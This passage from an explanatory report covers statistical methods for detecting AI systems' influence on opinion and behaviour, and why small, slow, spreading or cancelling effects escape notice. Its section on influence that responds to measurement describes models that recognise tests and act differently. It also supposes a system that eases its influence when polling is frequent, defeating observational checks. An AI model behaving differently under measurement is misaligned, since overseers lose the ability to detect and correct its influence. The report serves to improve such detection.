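The next table compares these results with the monthly poll. The last two columns show what share of the public an AI would have to influence, all in the same direction, to produce a shift that the poll had an 80% chance of detecting. The comparison is rough because it treats one point on an opinion scale as equal to one percentage point of support.

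| Influence | Shift among people reached | Share of public needed, independent months | Share needed, autocorrelation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 21 points | 8% | 14% |
| Conversation with the most persuasive model (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 11.8 points | 15% | 26% |
| Conversation about a petition | About 10 points | 17% | 30% |
| Pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters | 3.9 points | 44% | 77% |
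| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 1 point | Over 100% | Over 100% |

The poll averages a whole year, so these shares also assume the effect lasts that long. If only 40% of it remained after the first month and then held steady, an AI would have to reach about two and a half times as many people. For the most persuasive model, that would be between a third and two-thirds of the public.

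Few people seem to have such conversations by choice. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who have ever discussed an election with a chatbot could be much larger. But there is little reason to think that chatbots have argued a quarter of the public into the same position.

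This poll would therefore be likely to reveal an AI's influence only if the AI were very persuasive and very widely used for political discussion. The hidden instruction would have gone undetected even if everyone in the country had used that chatbot for eight weeks and it had pushed them all in the same direction.

### Small shifts and close votes

A shift that is too small to detect can still decide an election. Suppose 49.6% of voters would support a proposal without the chatbot. The diluted effect of 0.94 points raises support to just over 50.5%, and the proposal passes. If the months are autocorrelated, the researcher with two years of polls would have had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the effect. Velez and colleagues similarly call their own result modest but large enough to matter in a close election.

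Small effects also add up across people. If a chatbot with a billion weekly users made one in a thousand of them seriously lonely, it would affect a million people. But the rate of serious loneliness among users would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, well within a survey's margin of error.

For these reasons, a null result is most useful when researchers state it as an upper bound. Velez and colleagues asked about a basic income of $1,500 a month and treated support as a vote in favour. The hidden instruction moved these imaginary votes by 1 point in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The effect was not statistically significant, but it is more informative to say that it was probably no larger than 3.7 points, which is more than enough to decide many elections. Humlum and Vestergaard present their Danish results this way, ruling out average effects above 2% on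 earnings and hours.

For a study of the whole public, the bound on the AI's effect on its users is much looser. Suppose the monthly poll shows a rise of 0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.07. The 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 2.4, so the poll rules out a rise in public support of more than about 2.4 points. If the chatbot reached only 20% of the public, its average effect on users could still be as large as 12 points, which is more than the effect of any model in Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment. It would therefore be misleading to report that the chatbot had no effect on public opinion.

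The bound also accounts only for random error. If an unrelated scandal lowered support for the policy by 2 points in the same year, the chatbot's true effect could be as high as 4.4 points.

Before looking at the data, researchers can decide what size of effect would matter and check whether the study could rule it out. If one point could swing a vote, a poll with a standard error of 1.07 points can rule out an effect that large only if its estimate falls about a point or more below zero.

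## Would these methods catch subtle influence by a capable system?

Studies can miss small effects, but they can also produce estimates near zero when an AI has changed many people. This can happen if the AI's influence builds slowly, spreads to people who don't use it, or pushes users in opposite directions. Influence is even harder to detect if the system behaves differently when someone is measuring its effects.

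### Slow influence and influence that spreads

An interrupted time series needs an earlier trend that the AI did not affect. Suppose a chatbot has raised support for a policy by 0.1 points a month since its launch, and a researcher's records begin after that launch. The researcher looks for a break in the trend when the company releases a new version, which influences people at the same rate. Support rises by 0.1 points a month before and after the release, so the estimated effect is zero. That is correct for the difference between the two versions, but over the next three years the chatbot adds 3.6 points, which the researcher would mistake for a trend that would have continued without the chatbot.

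A staggered rollout can miss an effect that is slow to appear. If one office gets an AI assistant in January, another gets it in July, and the effect takes nine months to appear, the offices will look alike until July. When the effect appears in the first office in October, both offices will already have the assistant, leaving no office without it for comparison.

Difference-in-differences and synthetic controls are most vulnerable to influence that spreads. If a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by 2 points, and talking to those users shifts everyone else's by 1.5, comparing the two groups shows an effect of only 0.5 points. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes personal exposure, in which someone chooses to use an AI, from ambient exposure to AI in their surroundings, but acknowledges that the two overlap. For example, someone may choose to scroll through health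 posts while an algorithm selects which ones appear. When nearly everyone has some ambient exposure, researchers have no clearly untreated group for comparison.

Comparisons between occupations miss any effect that is the same in all of them, and studies of bans and outages miss effects that persist after people lose access.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A chatbot then moves half of its users up by 2 points and the other half down by 2. The average is still 50, so a study that compares averages will find no effect, however many people it includes. How much the spread of opinions changes depends on who moves in which direction.

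| Who moves up 2 points (the rest move down 2) | Average | Standard deviation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has moved yet | 50 | 20.0 | |
| A random half | 50 | 20.1 | Over 300,000 |
| Everyone above the average | 50 | 21.6 | About 1,300 |
| Everyone below the average | 50 | 18.4 | About 1,200 |

The last column shows how many people a study would need in each group, users and non-users, for an 80% chance of detecting the change in spread if opinions follow a bell curve. Detecting a 2-point shift in the average would take about 1,600 people in each group. Polarisation, in the third row, is therefore no harder to detect than an ordinary shift of the same size, provided the researcher thinks to compare the spread. The hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues tested had an effect like the one in the last row, because it moved supporters and opponents of a basic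 income towards each other.

The random half is far harder to detect unless the researcher knows what determines the direction. If the chatbot moved women up and men down, a researcher who analysed them separately would need about 3,200 users and 3,200 non-users, half of them women. A researcher who didn't know that the direction depended on sex would have to search many subgroups and would probably find some false effects.

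Averages can also hide changes in an AI system's accuracy. A hospital algorithm's overall accuracy can stay the same while its accuracy for particular groups of patients changes (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

### Missing records and altered records

An AI that made people more cautious or more reckless could greatly change how often they drop an idea before telling anyone about it, but no statistical agency counts this, so researchers would have no direct record of the change. Related outcomes, such as the number of new businesses, might reflect some of the effect, but they also depend on interest rates, taxes and many other factors.

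AI can also alter the records that researchers rely on. Feng and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions within 30 days. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients it flags would return without extra care. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for all 100 and prevent half of the returns, the hospital records only 30, and the algorithm looks less accurate than it is. Doctors' trust in the algorithm could also make it look more accurate than it is, if they were more willing to readmit emergency patients whom it had labelled high-risk.

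Surveys and social media have a similar problem. If people let a chatbot fill in an online questionnaire, the results partly measure the chatbot's output. If AI systems run some of the accounts on a platform, a change in average behaviour may reflect a change in the AI accounts rather than in people.

Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, propose a way to estimate effects on people when nobody can tell which accounts are human, using groups of accounts with different expected shares of humans. In a simplified example, a change to a platform raises daily posts by an average of 1.3 per account in a group that is 90% human and by 2.5 in a group that is 50% human. If people respond the same way in both groups, and AI accounts do too, the change must have added an average of 1 daily post per human and 4 per AI account.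 The full method also allows accounts to affect one another. Overman and colleagues tested it on a simulated platform. It requires a good estimate of how likely each account is to be human, which will become harder to make as AI accounts become more convincing.

### Influence that responds to measurement

Influence can have any of these properties by accident. A system, or the company running it, may also change its behaviour because of what researchers are measuring. For example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests were running. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes AI models that recognise some safety tests and behave differently during them.

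Such a response can arise without anyone intending it. For example, a recommender trained to improve users' scores on a wellbeing survey may learn to improve only the aspects of wellbeing that the survey measures.

Observational designs depend on the assumption that exposure to the AI is unrelated to what the outcome, or its trend, would have been without the AI. A system would break this assumption if it raised support for a policy only where support would otherwise have fallen.

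| | Change without the AI | AI's effect | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| South | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the North's change from the South's and gives an effect of −2. The true effect in the South is +2. The estimate has the wrong sign because exposure depended on what would have happened without it, as it did when Facebook's algorithm showed ads to people already likely to buy.

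A system that responds to measurement can create this dependence even if it has no information about opinion. Pollsters ask more questions before elections, when opinion is often changing for other reasons. If the system influenced people less when polls were frequent, its influence would vary with the electoral calendar and so be related to how opinion would have changed without it.

The usual checks do not solve this problem. False-date tests, and limits based on how quickly groups drifted apart in the past, use past bias to predict bias during the study, which is unreasonable if the study itself changes the system's behaviour. Assigning exposure at random breaks the link between exposure and the outcomes people would otherwise have had, but the result may describe only how the system behaves while researchers are studying it.

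### The dispute over Facebook's 2020 experiment

Even an accidental change during a study can make a randomised experiment hard to interpret. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the 2020 election experiment with chronological feeds. It involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. On Facebook, the algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

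Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's algorithm changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. Meta, which owns Facebook, had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the article by Guess and colleagues did not report them. The control group therefore had an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the study. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election on 3 November.

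A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content indexed to 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59 over the whole experiment. Of the experiment's 91 days, 51 came after 3 November. If the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 68 without them. The algorithm would then still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 32% rather than 41%.

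The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing periods before and after a date on which Americans also voted. The study of Musk's posts before and after the attempt on Trump's life has the same weakness. The two teams also measured untrustworthiness differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sources, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them.

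The original researchers replied that their results applied to "the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time". They agreed that readers should not extend the results to other algorithms, but said their overall conclusions still stood and their article had warned that a different algorithm might produce different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports this reply and a comment from Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, that Facebook had publicly announced changes but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. It had funded the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors, but had no right to approve the article before publication.

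Both sides have a reasonable point. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for the weeks the experiment ran, but the experiment could not show what Facebook's algorithm normally did, which many readers wanted to know.

The public still doesn't know exactly what changed. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One measure made posts containing phrases associated with claims of voter fraud less visible. Meta ended it on 30 November, then brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Other measures ended in early December. The control group may therefore have had several different algorithms in three months.

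Nobody in the dispute showed that Meta had made the changes to influence the experiment, and preventing unrest after an election was a sufficient reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its public image by changing its algorithm when it knows researchers are studying it. Platforms do not register algorithm changes in advance, the way the researchers registered their plans for the experiment.

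UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a newer study from the same collaboration, which found that most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources and that removing those sources did not measurably change beliefs. The misinformation researcher who wrote the commentary warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves of blame. If most people saw little of this content, removing it could hardly have changed the average, and even a large effect on a small group of heavy readers might not have shown up.

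As Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since 2020 that repeating that year's experiments would not settle the matter.

### Why a large effect would be hard to hide

Bagchi and colleagues found evidence of the break-glass changes in data that Meta had released for other research. This is one reason to doubt that a system could have a large influence for long without leaving evidence. If an AI persuaded a tenth of a country to change how they voted, the change would probably appear in polls, election results, donations and what people said to their families. Disguising the effect on all of these would be much harder than disguising it on one.

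Combining several records can also reveal an effect that each is too noisy to reveal alone. In the earlier polling example with autocorrelation, the true shift was 0.94 points, the standard error was 1.07 and the chance of detection was about one in seven. If ten records measured the same shift with independent errors of that size, their average would have a standard error of 0.34, and the chance of detection would rise to about four in five. The records would need different sources of noise, so ten polls would not be enough, because they would all pick up the same real swings in opinion.

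A system may also be unable to predict which outcomes researchers will examine. The podcast recordings that Yakura and colleagues collected date back to years before anyone thought of counting "delve". A model talking to one person has little basis for predicting whether that person will take part in a survey next month, so a survey is harder to recognise than a safety test. Volkswagen's software failed for a similar reason. It was prepared for official tests, but outside researchers found much higher emissions when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

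This argument is strongest for large effects with a consistent direction. It is much weaker for a shift of one point, which can still decide a close vote. Finding that many records have changed also doesn't show that an AI changed them.

### Random holdouts

A company can improve detection by withholding a system, or one of its features, from a small, randomly chosen group of users. This holdout works like any randomised experiment, and a permanent one also covers periods when researchers are not running a special study.

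Large platforms could detect very small effects this way. If a company with 10 million users withheld a feature from 1% of them, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.009 standard deviations for an outcome it recorded for everyone. Opinions are harder to measure because the company would have to survey users. If only 2,000 people in the holdout responded, the minimum would be at least 0.06 standard deviations, unless the researchers could adjust for earlier answers. This minimum is nearly twice the effect of Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction.

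The holdout group loses any benefits of the feature, and the company must maintain two versions of its product. Its members may also switch to a rival's AI. They still live among users, so the comparison misses most of the influence that spreads from person to person, as it would have in the Facebook voting experiment. To address this, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting whole sections of a social network, which requires good data on who knows whom. Even then, a holdout can't show how society would differ if nobody had the AI.

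### Planned rollouts

A company that intends to release an AI everywhere can choose by lottery which cities get it first. Comparing whole cities captures influence that spreads within them. Abadie and Zhao (2022), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, give the example of a ride-sharing company that tests higher pay on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers work longer hours and take trips from the others, which biases the comparison. Raising pay for every driver in the city avoids this bias.

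However, a lottery can easily produce unequal groups when there are few cities. Suppose four equally large cities have baseline outcomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a lottery gives the AI to two of them. In four of the six possible draws, the groups' average outcomes differ by at least 10 points before the AI arrives. These differences would average out over many repetitions, but the company will release the AI only once.

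Abadie and Zhao therefore use synthetic controls to choose the cities in advance. Their method looks for a group to treat that resembles the whole country and an untreated group that matches it. In this example, it could give the AI to the cities at 10 and 40 and use those at 20 and 30 for comparison, so that both groups average 25. *Synthetic Design* (Doudchenko, Khosravi and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar approach in simulations using unemployment data from US states. The approach produced smaller errors and more statistical power than random assignment.

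The improvement depends on the match continuing to hold, and the method protects less well than a lottery against unrecorded differences. A reasonable compromise is to form two matched groups and toss a coin to decide which one gets the AI. Abadie and Zhao's basic design permits this because swapping the groups doesn't change how well they match.

City-wide tests can be expensive, and people may resent getting a useful system late or losing it when the test ends. Measuring a slow effect requires a long and probably unpopular delay before the remaining cities get the AI. City-wide tests also miss influence that crosses city boundaries, as much of the influence of chatbots and social media does.

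### Small random changes to outputs

Researchers can learn about a system's influence by making small random changes to what it does, without withholding the system from anyone. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google developed such a method in their 2014 paper *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*.

Imagine a recommender that scores each user's interest in cooking and shows more cooking videos to people with higher scores. If seeing the videos makes people watch more of them, a higher score today leads to a higher score tomorrow. The two scores would be similar even without this feedback, because people's interests are fairly stable. The method therefore adds a small random number to each score before the recommender uses it. These numbers have no connection with anyone's interests, so they can affect tomorrow's scores only through feedback:

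estimated feedback = covariance(tomorrow's score, today's random number) / variance(random numbers)

standard error ≈ s / (r × √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of tomorrow's scores, r is the standard deviation of the random numbers and n is the number of users. With s = 1, r = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the standard error is 0.032. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting feedback in which each extra point today adds 0.09 points tomorrow. Halving r would require four times as many users for the same precision. Using today's score to help predict tomorrow's reduces s and makes the test more sensitive.

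The method can help detect subtle influence because the researcher doesn't need to know how the feedback happens. Wager and colleagues tried it on about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier, using half of them to simulate feedback. It recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, but they had created that feedback themselves. The method also assumes that feedback simply adds to the next score, and it misses influence that never returns to the system's own data, such as cooking videos leading people to argue about politics over dinner.

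A company could adapt the idea by slightly varying how often a chatbot mentions some option, then tracking what users do. Some users would get slightly worse answers, and the company would need to measure an outcome outside the conversation.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a blunter test for systems that make yes-or-no predictions. Their method, OPAB, assigns the predictions by coin toss and checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If they do, the predictions are affecting what happens. The researchers estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

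N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

where a₀ and a₁ are the shares of cases in which the outcome occurs after a "no" and a "yes". For shares of 50% and 51%, N is about 19,200. At that size, however, the expected difference only just reaches the significance threshold, so the test would detect the effect about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 39,200 cases in each group.

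Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of effect size and sample size that are too small for the test to detect the effect. They found an example in data from a fashion website that had randomly varied the position of recommended items. Treating position as the prediction, they found a tiny effect on clicks in the men's data, but the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.

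OPAB can also miss large effects. If a "yes" made the outcome more likely for half the people and less likely for the other half, the effects could cancel out in the totals. So a significant difference is evidence of influence, but finding none does not rule influence out. Random predictions are also unacceptable in many settings where influence matters most, such as deciding whether a patient should receive palliative or curative care.

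### Plans, logs and laboratory tests

Choosing the main outcome in advance reduces false positives and costs little, but it can make researchers overlook effects they didn't expect. Giglietto's *Platform Governance and Research Data Access* summarises Munger's argument that strict advance plans and corrections for multiple tests made the 2020 Meta studies more likely to find no effect.

A company, and potentially its AI, can also learn from a public plan what researchers will measure. Researchers can file a dated plan confidentially and publish it afterwards, or choose some outcomes at random. If an AI affected 5 of 100 possible outcomes and researchers examined 10 at random, they would have about a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. They would still need enough data to detect the effect.

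With usage logs, outside researchers could see what people asked, what the system answered and when its behaviour changed. A record of algorithm changes would have prevented much of the confusion over the Facebook experiment. Bagchi and colleagues note that access has worsened and that, since 2022, Meta has not updated the dataset they used. They see the European Union's Digital Services Act as one possible remedy. Jackson argues that researchers shouldn't have to rely on what the project's independent observer called "independence by permission".

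Conversation logs are extremely private, and protecting them is expensive and may require removing details that researchers need. Even complete logs don't show what users would have done without the AI, or what they said to other people afterwards. If the company decides what to keep, the logs may also omit important information. Facebook's logs, for example, lacked the details of each advertising auction.

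*Platform-independent experiments on social media* (Allen and Tucker, 2025) discusses a method by Piccardi and colleagues for running experiments without the platform's cooperation. Browser extensions make this possible by changing what volunteers see on a website. The extensions work only for people who install them and don't reach phone apps, and the results can become outdated if the platform later changes.

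Laboratory tests can show whether a suspected mechanism is real. In the word-choice experiment, for example, people adopted a chatbot's vocabulary in their own speech without noticing. Such tests cost less than city-wide rollouts, but they usually last minutes and involve people who know they are in a study. They can show that an effect is possible but not how large it is in everyday life. A model might also recognise the test and behave differently.

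Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining experiments with observational evidence and theories of how individual behaviour produces collective change, but this is hard to do. *From More to Better* (2026), which draws on a roundtable of academics and industry researchers, discusses how to combine experimental, observational and synthetic evidence and finds that some of the questions are still open. A laboratory result and a national trend could both be correct but unrelated. To connect them, researchers need a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, such as which words should become more common, among which people and when.
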